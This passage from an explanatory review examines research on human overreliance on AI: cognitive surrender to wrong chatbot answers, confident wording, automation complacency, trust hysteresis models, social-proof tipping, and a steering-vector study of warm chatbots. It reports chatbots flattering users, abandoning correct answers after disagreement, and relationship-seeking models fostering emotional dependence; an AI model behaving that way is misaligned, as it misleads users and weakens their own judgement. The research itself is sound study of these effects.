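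### Cognitive surrender

Participants in those experiments had no choice about hearing the advice. In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people could decide whether to ask for it. The experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

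Most participants could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they used it, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Another 121 people worked alone and solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and about 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those who worked alone (an average of 77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were set to be wrong.

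Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when using a calculator.

However, the researchers inferred surrender from people's answers. They therefore counted people who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, as well as people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. As a result, the 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. The fall in accuracy is a better guide to its effect. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone, even though they left the chatbot closed on nearly half the puzzles. If it affected answers only when people opened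 it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528).

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but there was no reliable sign that they became worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers and accepted the other 58%, while the control group rejected only 20%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so their reliance had better resolution, in the first section's terms. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. These participants also did better on a puzzle they had to solve alone (64% correct, compared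 with 42%), so they may simply have been thinking harder.

Some of that acceptance may have been reasonable given what people knew. The chatbot was ChatGPT, and anyone who had seen it solve similar puzzles had reason to expect it to be right more than half the time. That acceptance was still overreliance, because the chatbot's performance in the experiment did not justify it.

### Confident wording

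Shaw and Nave's chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently, but they did not compare this with other wordings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also did not test whether human-like cues lead people to surrender.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) varied how confident the AI's wording was. Participants spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each of the three languages. They saw difficult geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening expressed near-certainty, they relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

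Hedges such as "I think" made people rely on answers less, but this effect was weaker in Japanese, where speakers hedge routinely. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues add that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt, than on emphatic ones.

They then estimated how often a confidently worded answer would be wrong and the reader would rely on it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong in 11% of the English answers that it worded with near-certainty. If people rely on 66% of such answers, the estimate is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%. For Japanese, it was about 12%. Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which is plausible here because they saw only the answers' opening words. But the error rates came from a different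 set of questions, and they would be different for today's models.

Hedging helps people only if the chatbot hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Two of the three models that Rathi and colleagues tested were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or doubtful, so a reader who rejected their hedged answers would have rejected good and bad answers alike. Experiments cited in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's accuracy. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an AI that overstated its confidence, but they saw the right answer every time.

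### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also found, in the transcripts of their experiments, that people were more likely to side with an LLM that had flattered them. If the LLM did so in its first message, the odds that it would persuade the participant were about 2.5 times as high, even after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, because they did not assign flattery at random. GPT-5, the LLM in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, down from 40% for the earlier model.

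*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did use random assignment. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In the 2025 preprint, participants rated the quality of its answers 9% higher.

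Here, trust increased without any evidence of better advice. Nobody can look up the correct answer to a quarrel, so users may never recognize even very bad advice as an error. People may also value something other than accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, found that most people who could choose between AI response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

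When a question has a correct answer, sycophancy can make errors harder to notice by matching them to what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Suppose Ruth wrongly insists that her overtime pay is tax-free, and the chatbot gives in. She now has little reason to check the answer, because it agrees with her. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) summarises earlier work in which highly sycophantic systems made people rely more on incorrect advice when solving problems, often without their realising it.

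### Does reliable automation make people complacent?

The share of errors that people notice may also depend on how reliable the system is. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. In a classic demonstration, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed a fault, and participants were supposed to step in.

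The automation's reliability stayed constant for one group of people and kept changing for another. After about 20 minutes, the first group was catching far fewer of its failures than the second. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures well whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that people stop watching steady automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention.

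Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missing a failure does not prove that someone was watching too little. A person with several tasks should look only occasionally at a gauge that rarely goes wrong, and will sometimes miss a fault even if they check it on the best schedule. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that people look less often.

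Dekker and Hollnagel went further in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that the term "complacency" labels a failure without explaining it. If the only evidence that an operator was complacent is that they missed a failure, complacency cannot also be the reason they missed it. The same objection applies to cognitive surrender when the only evidence for it is that someone accepted a wrong answer.

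Researchers can meet the objection by observing the checking itself. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey recorded which information people looked up before they accepted an automated fault diagnosis, and compared it with what they would have needed to verify the diagnosis. People often looked up too little. Those who had seen the system make mistakes during training checked more than those who had only been told that it could. Checking too little may still have been reasonable, since checking takes time and people may judge that catching a rare error isn't worth the effort.

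### How a better system can let more errors through

If people catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, they lose some of the benefit of the improvement, and occasionally all of it. The share of answers that are wrong and that the user misses is (1 − r)(1 − m), where r is the share of answers that are right and m is the share of errors the user catches. If Ruth's chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and she catches 60% of its errors, she misses the other 40%, which is 4% of all answers. A new version is wrong only 5% of the time, but she relaxes and catches only 10% of its errors, so she now misses errors in 4.5% of all answers.

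She would have had to catch at least 20% of the new version's errors to be no worse off. In the extended Beta model, her long-run trust would also rise from 0.86, slightly below the old version's reliability of 0.90, to 0.99, above the new version's 0.95.

These catch rates are invented, and a fall from 60% to 10% is steep. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a good record can lower catch rates when people get feedback. In the fifth conversation, participants accepted 71% of false claims from an advisor that had been right half the time and 96% from one that had always been right. At those rates, the second advisor would mislead people more often only if it made more than about three-quarters as many errors as the first. If the first kept being wrong half the time, the second would have to be wrong more than about 37% of the time. A large improvement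 in reliability would therefore still have left people better off. These percentages come from only 21 and 24 people, though, who were discussing questions they felt unsure about.

A smaller improvement could more easily backfire, especially if it led a whole group of users to stop checking at once. For Ruth, going from 4% to 4.5% may be worth it to spend much less time checking if each mistake costs a few dollars, but not if one could lead to a large penalty.

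## Why reliance can switch abruptly and depend on past experience

Trust can fall gradually, but reliance is often a choice between two options. An operator either leaves a pump on automatic or controls it by hand, and a person with a question either asks a chatbot or works out the answer alone. A small loss of trust may therefore change nothing, or it may lead the person to stop using the chatbot altogether. If it takes more trust to resume using the chatbot than to keep using it, whether someone relies on it today also depends on whether they were already relying on it.

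### One threshold for leaving and another for returning

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) presents a model that works this way. In decision field theory, a person weighing two options builds up a preference over time and chooses once it passes a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory to someone who has to keep choosing between automatic and manual control.

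The model moves forward in small steps. At each step, the person holds one belief about how capable the automation is and another about their own capability. When they can see how well the automation is doing, their belief moves part of the way towards the truth:

new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) / b₁.

Here b₁ describes how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. If b₁ is 1, the belief jumps straight to the truth, and if b₁ is 10, it closes a tenth of the gap at each step. Trust, T, then follows the belief, B, with a lag:

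T(n) = (1 − g) · T(n−1) + g · B(n) + noise,

where n is the number of the step and g sets how quickly trust catches up. Self-confidence follows the person's belief about their own capability by the same rule.

A person's preference for automation, P, is their trust in it minus their self-confidence. Someone working by hand switches to the automation when P rises above +h, and someone using the automation takes over when P falls below −h. Between the two thresholds, people continue with whatever they were doing.

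Suppose Ruth's self-confidence is 0.6 and h is 0.27, the value Gao and Lee used. She stops using the chatbot if her trust falls below 0.33, and then goes back to it only if her trust rises above 0.87. At a trust of 0.6, she might be using it or not, depending on whether she was using it before. This dependence on past reliance is called hysteresis.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant, like the one in Lee and Moray's study. In some of the four-minute trials, either the automatic or the manual controls developed faults, which grew larger from trial to trial. Most people used automatic control for all of a trial or none of it. The model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in how people divided their time, depending on the condition. Removing the threshold made the simulated operators keep switching between automatic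 and manual control, and the fit in one condition dropped from 79% to 6%. When the threshold was about 0.7, they never changed their first choice, and the fit was 4%.

This is some evidence for a threshold, but Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. The all-or-nothing pattern also has a simpler explanation. Every trial began on automatic, and the size of the fault stayed the same until the trial ended. A person who decided just once, near the start of each trial, whether to stay on automatic would also have used it for nearly all or nearly none of the trial, even with no memory of the previous trial.

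### Abrupt changes without memory

A response can be steep without depending on the past. In Gao and Lee's simulations, the probability of using the automation followed an S-shaped curve,

100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(P + 0.09))) per cent.

This gives 11% when trust is half a unit below self-confidence, 61% when they are equal and 95% when trust is half a unit above. The first half-unit increase in trust adds 50 percentage points, the second adds 34, and a third would add only about 4.

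Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, used a simpler switch to model 16 people in a driving simulator. Each driver had one threshold each for trust, perceived risk and mental workload. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. There is no range in which the driver carries on as before, so the past matters only because trust, risk and workload take time to change.

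The simulated car drove itself perfectly, and roadworks sometimes made the drive harder. Jeevanandam and Jain's model fitted several of the drivers well, and most drivers' decisions to switch were associated with their trust, their sense of risk or both. One threshold may be enough for these drivers. But a single drive with a car that never failed is not a strong test of whether people are slow to return to a system after it fails.

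In some models, trust itself jumps. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Monir Rabby and co-workers, in which a person's trust in a robot is zero until the robot's performance reaches a certain fraction of the person's own. Trust then jumps to a small positive value, starts to climb once the robot's performance passes a higher level, and eventually reaches 1. This model has thresholds but no hysteresis, because the same levels of human and robot performance always produce the same trust, whether the robot has been getting better or worse.

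Even in Gao and Lee's model, the effect of the past wears off. They set h at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise that each step adds to P. If trust and self-confidence are equal on average and g is 0.5, as in their simulations, P is above +h on about one step in 20 and below −h equally often. An operator between the thresholds will eventually switch by chance, so after enough steps it no longer matters which kind of control they started with. For differences in people's reliance to last longer, a model must include something that stops them from learning.

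### Why people who give up a tool may not come back

One such obstacle is that people often have to use a tool to find out how good it is. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can watch at any time from automation they can judge only while using it. An air traffic controller can see how the radar is performing even when ignoring what it shows, but nobody can tell whether a photocopier has started sorting pages properly without using it to sort some.

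If people can judge the automation only by using it, those who stop using it also stop learning about it. In the model, their belief then drifts back towards whatever they believed before they first used it:

new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / b₀.

Gao and Lee set b₀ at 50, so the belief closes 2% of the gap at each step. Suppose Ruth initially expected the chatbot's capability to be 0.8 and gave up on it after a run of bad answers. While she works alone, her trust climbs back towards 0.8 but never reaches the 0.87 she needs to start using the chatbot again. If we ignore the noise, she will never go back, even if the chatbot becomes perfect.

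If she had first expected 0.9, and her belief had fallen to 0.3 by the time she left, she would return after about 150 steps, whether or not the chatbot had improved. If it had not improved, she would then give it up again.

Gao and Lee simulated operators whose automation developed faults and later recovered. Operators who could watch the automation while working by hand noticed the recovery and went back to using it sooner than those who could not. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust in a faulty pump didn't fully recover after the pump improved, while participants in other studies went back to automation without delay. The explanation is plausible, but those experiments differed in other ways too.

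Chatbots fall in between. Ruth can't see how the chatbot would have answered a question she never asked, but asking one takes only a few seconds, and her friends may tell her that it has improved. She is more likely to stay away permanently if testing it fairly takes a lot of work, for example if she would have to redo a whole tax return to find out whether the chatbot got it right.

Too little trust can therefore be harder to correct than too much, because someone who trusts a poor tool keeps using it and encountering its errors, although they may not notice them.

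People can end up distrusting a good tool through bad luck. *Trusting* (2024), a mathematical paper about institutions rather than AI, models a person who repeatedly decides whether to trust an institution, learns from each result and considers only the immediate payoff. It derives the probability that this person stops trusting at some point.

Suppose, as a simpler rule, that people abandon a tool for good once its wrong answers outnumber its right ones by two. For a tool with reliability r above one half, the chance that this ever happens is ((1 − r)/r)². This is 18% for a tool that is right 70% of the time, 6% at 80% and 1% at 90%. Those who abandoned the 70% tool would do so mostly because its mistakes happened to come early. Others would keep using the same tool, and a survey of current users would miss everyone who had left.

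Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that trust itself follows a hysteresis cycle, with distrust at one end and calibrated trust at the other. The longer a person stays at either end, the harder it becomes to move them. Trust also becomes harder to change in Guo and Yang's model, but the cause is the amount of evidence the person has seen. Only in the first account would years of distrusting a system without using it make that distrust harder to change. Unrein and colleagues are considering people who must keep working with the system, which gives them a chance to get over their distrust. Their model is conceptual, and they have not tested it against data.

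### When a poor system improves

If early failures put people off for good, trust should stay low even when an unreliable system improves. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this over 300 trials in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Participants judged which of two colours was dominant in an image, with the help of an automated recommendation. The recommendations' accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

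Trust began high in the declining group and fell as the recommendations got worse, but it also fell in the improving group. In a second experiment, the recommendations improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

In a task with two possible answers, an aid that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so people who start with such an aid have good reason to dismiss it. A blog post from Dalhousie University, where the researchers work, reports that trust in the improving group kept falling even after the aid became perfect. It suggests that people decided early that the aid wasn't worth considering and then stopped checking whether it had improved. They also received no feedback, so they had no easy way to find out.

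However, many participants seem to have kept following the aid, whatever they said about their trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) note in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* that people in the improving group became more accurate as the aid did, while people in the declining group became less accurate.

The lack of feedback probably also matters because people who don't know the right answer may judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Suppose someone picks the dominant colour correctly 65% of the time without help. An aid that guesses at random will agree with them on 50% of trials, and a perfect aid will agree on only 65%. To this person, the perfect aid will seem only slightly better than the random one, and still wrong about a third of the time. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that reliability influenced trust more when people's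 self-confidence was higher, which fits this explanation if confident people were better at the task. However, the explanation can't account for the fall in trust, since agreement would still have risen a little.

The fall in trust did not recur in two later experiments from the same laboratory. Holland, Perry and Neyedli asked people to answer before and after they saw the recommendation, and analysed data from 80 of them. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested another 80 people and told them the right answer after every trial. In both studies, the reliability of the recommendations changed by 10 percentage points after every 50 trials.

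| Experiment | Feedback | Trust as reliability rose from 50% to 100% | Trust as reliability fell from 100% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell | Fell from a high level |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Steady | Steady, at about the same level |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Steady | Steady, at a higher level |

Holland and colleagues also measured how often people who disagreed with the aid changed their answer to match it. They call this dependence, but here it counts as reliance. Reliance tended to rise in the improving group and fall in the declining one. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant on its own. So reliance seems to have shifted slightly with the aid's reliability, while trust stayed the same.

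People's final answers also became more accurate when the aid improved. This is weak evidence that their reliance changed, because someone who accepts a fixed proportion of an aid's advice will do better as the advice gets better.

### Hysteresis or slow learning?

Two groups with different histories can trust the same system differently just because they learn slowly. Suppose people's trust equals the share of right answers they have seen so far. In the later experiments, the improving group reached 70% reliability in its third block of trials, after blocks at 50% and 60%, so its trust at the end of that block would be 60%. The declining group reached 70% in its fourth block, after 100%, 90% and 80%, so its trust would be 85%. The 25-point gap would come entirely from averaging over the past. It would disappear by the end of the experiment, because both groups would by then have seen 75%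 right answers overall.

Rittenberg and colleagues' results don't fit this kind of slow learning. People who began with high expectations might lose trust at first, but each right answer should raise it again, and by the end all the aid's answers were right. Yet trust kept falling, so people must have failed to notice the improvement or been reacting to something else, such as boredom with a long, repetitive task. A comparison group whose aid never changed would have shown how much trust falls from boredom alone.

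Holland and Neyedli's results look more like a lasting effect of early experience than like slow averaging. The group that started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and the gap did not close significantly even though everyone learned the right answers. Slow averaging would have closed the gap by the last trial.

However, Holland and Neyedli's test may overstate how certain the difference is. A test comparing 80 people in two groups should have 78 degrees of freedom for error (roughly, the number of independent observations left for judging the difference). Theirs has 452, which suggests that they counted repeated ratings from the same person as independent. They also didn't measure trust before the first trial, so some of the gap may have been there from the start. Finally, trust barely moved when an aid went from perfect to useless in front of people who knew every right answer,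 which is odd because trust closely followed the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' warning light.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) instead followed the same people as an AI began to make errors and later stopped. Their performance and self-reported reliance returned to their earlier levels, but their self-reported trust remained lower. This could be hysteresis, since people trusted the AI less than before under the same conditions, or trust could have been recovering slowly when the experiment ended.

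None of these studies settles the question, because none held reliability constant for long enough after the change to show whether trust converges. In the experiments with rising and falling reliability, only the last 50 trials were at the final level. The studies do suggest that a poor start can hold trust down for longer than the system's later record justifies, and that people may use a system more without saying that they trust it more.

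### How a group could tip

A group's reliance on AI can also depend on its past if people copy each other. Colleagues who see one another paste in AI answers without checking them may come to regard this as normal, which makes the next person less likely to check. Biswas calls this social proof and derives the conditions under which it could tip a whole population from checking to not checking. This result comes from a model, and Biswas did not test it on people.

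In the simplest version, each person chooses between accepting the AI's answer unchecked and being careful. The equation needs five symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The share of people who accept answers unchecked, from 0 to 1 |
| s | The strength of social proof: how much more attractive not checking becomes if everyone else does it |
| c | The advantage of being careful, apart from what other people do |
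| θ | Decisiveness: how consistently people choose the better option |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1 |

Being careful is worth a + c, where a is a baseline that both options share. Accepting an answer unchecked is worth a + su, so it becomes more attractive as more people do it. People usually choose the option worth more to them, but not always. Under a standard rule for such choices, the probability of accepting an answer unchecked is

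e^(θ(a + su)) / (e^(θ(a + su)) + e^(θ(a + c))).

Dividing the top and bottom by the top gives 1/(1 + e^(−θ(su − c))), which is σ(θ(su − c)). The baseline a has cancelled out. In a large population where everyone responds to the average behaviour, this probability is also the share of people who accept answers unchecked. The population is therefore in balance when

u = σ(θ(su − c)).

The share u appears on both sides because people's behaviour both affects and depends on what they see others do. The solutions are the points where the right-hand side, plotted against u, crosses the diagonal. The curve is S-shaped, and its slope at a crossing is θs·u(1 − u). It can cross the diagonal three times only if its slope at the middle crossing exceeds 1, the slope of the diagonal. Since u(1 − u) is at most ¼, this requires θs to be greater than 4.

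The curve also has to be in the right place. If care has a very large advantage, nearly everyone checks whatever the others do, and if it has none, hardly anyone does. The edges of the range in between are the values of c at which the curve just touches the diagonal. This happens where θs·u(1 − u) = 1, or

u = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(θs))).

Solving the balance equation for c gives c = su − (1/θ)·ln(u/(1 − u)), and substituting the two values of u gives the endpoints of the interval.

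With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, the two values of u are 0.21 and 0.79, and the interval for c runs from about 0.26 to 0.34. At c = 0.3, there are two stable states, with about 7% or about 93% of people accepting answers unchecked, and an unstable equilibrium at exactly 50%. If 40% of people don't check at first, the equation gives 35% at the next step, then 29%, and eventually 7%. If the share starts at 60%, it climbs to 93%.

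Now suppose the advantage of care changes slowly, for example because checking becomes more or less tedious.

| Advantage of care (c) | Share not checking, if most people checked before | Share not checking, if few people checked before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.35 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.34 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.26 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |

As c falls from 0.40 to 0.26, the share of people who don't check rises from 2% to 18%. When c falls to 0.25, the share jumps to 96%. Returning c to 0.26 does not undo the change. Most people start checking again only when c rises above 0.34, so the group shows hysteresis as well as an abrupt switch.

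These figures depend on a strong social effect. Biswas measures value on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. An s of 0.6 means seeing everyone else skip the check makes skipping it more attractive by more than half the value of a right answer. No one has measured s for AI users, and Biswas lists it among the quantities researchers would need to estimate from records of people's work.

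### Why the full simulation changed smoothly

Biswas's full simulation, introduced in the first section, has 400 users who differ in ability and in skill at checking. In the main tests of social proof, these users had hard tasks and a poor AI.

Adding social proof lowered the share of tasks on which users checked the AI's answer from 0.292 to 0.004 and raised overreliance from 0.303 to 0.513. Biswas measures overreliance by how often users accept wrong answers unchecked, with partly right answers counting half. But checking declined smoothly when Biswas increased s in steps from 0 to 0.6. Populations that started with low trust and with high trust ended up in the same state at every value of s, so there was no hysteresis. This was true even at θ = 30, where θs reaches 18.

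Biswas gives several reasons. Users differ, so they don't all reach their tipping points together. Chance matters in a finite population, and the advantage of care changes as users learn. Differences between users also weaken the feedback. If they reduce its effective strength to a fraction ρ, there can be two stable states only if θs exceeds 4/ρ. At ρ = 0.6, for example, θs must exceed about 6.7, so a θs of 6 is too low.

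A rough calculation suggests that the choice of a poor AI and hard tasks may also have mattered. Overreliance was already 0.30 without social proof, compared with about 0.52 when almost nobody verified, so users were probably accepting answers unchecked on more than half of tasks before social pressure began. In the simple equation, that means c was around zero or slightly negative, but two stable states require c to be above 0.26 when θ is 10 and s is 0.6, and above 0.13 when θ is 30. If this is right, the population had no stable state of widespread checking that could collapse. Tasks on which checking is clearly worthwhile would be a better place to look for a sudden collapse in checking.

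Biswas expects real overreliance to build up gradually, and points out that a gradual decline in checking is harder to notice than a sudden one. The simulation also treats copying other people's behaviour separately from learning from their experience. When users only learned how the AI had performed for their neighbours, their opinions of it became more alike, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 or 0.31, whatever the shape of the network.

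The same feedback can also increase verification. Biswas started from a population in which people could see each other using the AI unchecked and verified only 4% of the time. Verification rose to 100% when people could also see others verifying and were strongly influenced by it. Weakening the influence of others' unchecked use instead raised it to 17%. Cutting the effort of verification to a quarter raised it only to 12%, because users were still under the same social pressure not to check.

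### When developers respond to less checking

In Biswas's model, the AI's quality doesn't depend on how much people check it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model a repeated game in which developers can respond to users' behavior. Developers can build safe AI, at an extra cost, or unsafe AI, at the risk of a penalty. Users choose whether to adopt the AI and can check what the developer has done, also at a cost. Over time, both groups copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. This too is a model, with no observations of real users or companies.

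Bashir and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring, which makes it a behaviour rather than an attitude. Some of their users have a memory much like Ruth's. One strategy checks every round until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. Another stops using the AI after three unsafe rounds, then checks only a quarter of the time whether it has become safe.

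The population can settle into three simple long-run states: nobody uses the AI and it is unsafe, everyone uses it and it is unsafe, or everyone uses it and it is safe. Universal use of safe AI is stable if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of making it safe. Universal use of unsafe AI is stable if the penalty is lower than that cost and users still gain from the AI. The state with no users is stable whenever using the unsafe AI would leave people worse off.

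If unsafe AI harms its users and the penalty is high enough, universal use of safe AI and universal rejection of unsafe AI are both stable, and the population's starting point decides which one it reaches. Rejection persists for a reason similar to Ruth's. A developer without users earns nothing from making its product safe, and a user who tries the product finds it unsafe. Bashir and colleagues found that strategies that reduce checking after good experiences strongly affect which state the population reaches and how quickly, though they don't change which states are possible.

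They also varied how much each check reduced a user's payoff, with a penalty that was too low by itself to stop developers from making unsafe AI. When the reduction was small, developers kept their AI safe. When it was 0.5, compared with a payoff of 4 for using a safe AI, the population cycled. Users stopped checking because the AI was safe, developers took advantage by making it unsafe, and users started checking again. When the reduction was 1, most users at first adopted the AI without checking. Developers then switched to unsafe AI, and adoption collapsed.

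The cost of checking at which this happens depends on how people learn. In another version of the model, users and developers learned by trial and error from their own results instead of copying others. Most developers still built safe AI at a cost of 1, and safety collapsed only at around 2. When these learners experimented more, 56% of developers built safe AI even at a cost of 2. The few users who still checked made unsafe AI less profitable. The model therefore gives a reason to expect a breakdown when the cost of checking gets too high, but it can't be used to predict how high that would be in practice.

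The two models differ on how much it would help to make checking easier. Bashir and colleagues make this one of their main recommendations, but it was the weakest remedy Biswas tried. The results differ because of what a check does in each model. In Biswas's model, a check mainly protects the person who makes it, and easier checking does little to counter the influence of what everyone else is doing. In Bashir and colleagues' model, each check also puts pressure on the developer, so a few careful users can protect many careless ones. Which model fits Ruth's chatbot better depends on whether its developer would find out, and lose money, if a small number of users caught its mistakes.

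## How emotional dependence varies with a chatbot's behaviour and with time

A chatbot's manner can make people more or less attached to it, even if its answers are no better or worse. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 people in the UK each talked to one of five versions of the same language model, which ranged from cold to very warm. People felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, though they found those versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

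### Five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied how "relationship-seeking" an AI was. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, tells users about itself and signals that it cares about them. A relationship-avoiding AI is formal and impersonal.

The simplest way to create five versions would be to give the model five different instructions, but users can often undo an instruction by asking the AI to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations. Each layer of an LLM represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

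new activations = old activations + λ · v.

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. To find v, Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 pairs of responses, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding response. They trained v so that adding it made relationship-seeking responses more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely. They then applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. When λ is 0, the model behaves normally.

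The researchers used simulated conversations to test whether a user could change the AI's manner by asking it to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. With the steering strength λ set to 1.5 or −1.5, these requests moved the AI's relationship-seeking score by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They moved the scores of models given only written instructions by about 4 points. The unsteered model, which was the middle version, was also easy to change, so participants who got it had more influence over its manner than participants who got a steered version.

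Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations with the steered model. Their ratings of how relationship-seeking the AI seemed rose linearly with λ, so equal steps in λ produced roughly equal changes in how people perceived it. Without this check, a curve in the later results might only have meant that some steps changed people's perception more than others.

The warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic. The model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy makes people trust a chatbot more and want to use it again, so some of the effects of the warm versions may come from their readiness to agree.

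In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. Each person talked to one randomly chosen version of the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly chose whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether it could remember earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had just one session and answered more questions about a month later.

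### Moderate warmth had the most appeal

After every conversation, people rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Over the month, the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) scored higher than the two cold ones, by 7.4 points on likeability and 5.4 on engagingness. Appeal peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

Attachment followed a similar curve. Each Friday, people rated statements such as "I felt that the AI really understands me". The warm versions raised perceived understanding by 10.3 points and separation distress, meaning sadness that the week's conversations were over, by 6.0. They also raised people's comfort with sharing personal thoughts and their reliance on the AI by between 2 and 3 points each. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance combines acting on the AI's advice with wishing to talk to it between sessions.

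To describe the shape of these responses, Kirk and colleagues fitted a cubic curve,

outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³.

For likeability and engagingness, b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative. With the invented values b₁ = 6, b₂ = −3 and b₃ = −4, the five versions would compare with the unsteered model as follows.

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the unsteered model | −5 | −3.25 | 0 | +1.75 | −1 |

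Scores peak at λ = 0.5. On average, the warm versions score 0.4 points above the unsteered model and the cold ones 4.1 points below it, a difference of 4.5 points. A straight line with a slope of 3 would produce the same difference, so comparing all the warm versions with all the cold ones can show that warmth has an effect, but not whether a moderate amount works best.

There is good evidence that the response to warmth was not proportional. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each version, and predicted a curved response before running the smaller study. Their method also did not find a curve for every measure. People's belief that AI is really conscious rose steadily with λ, and a straight line fit it best.

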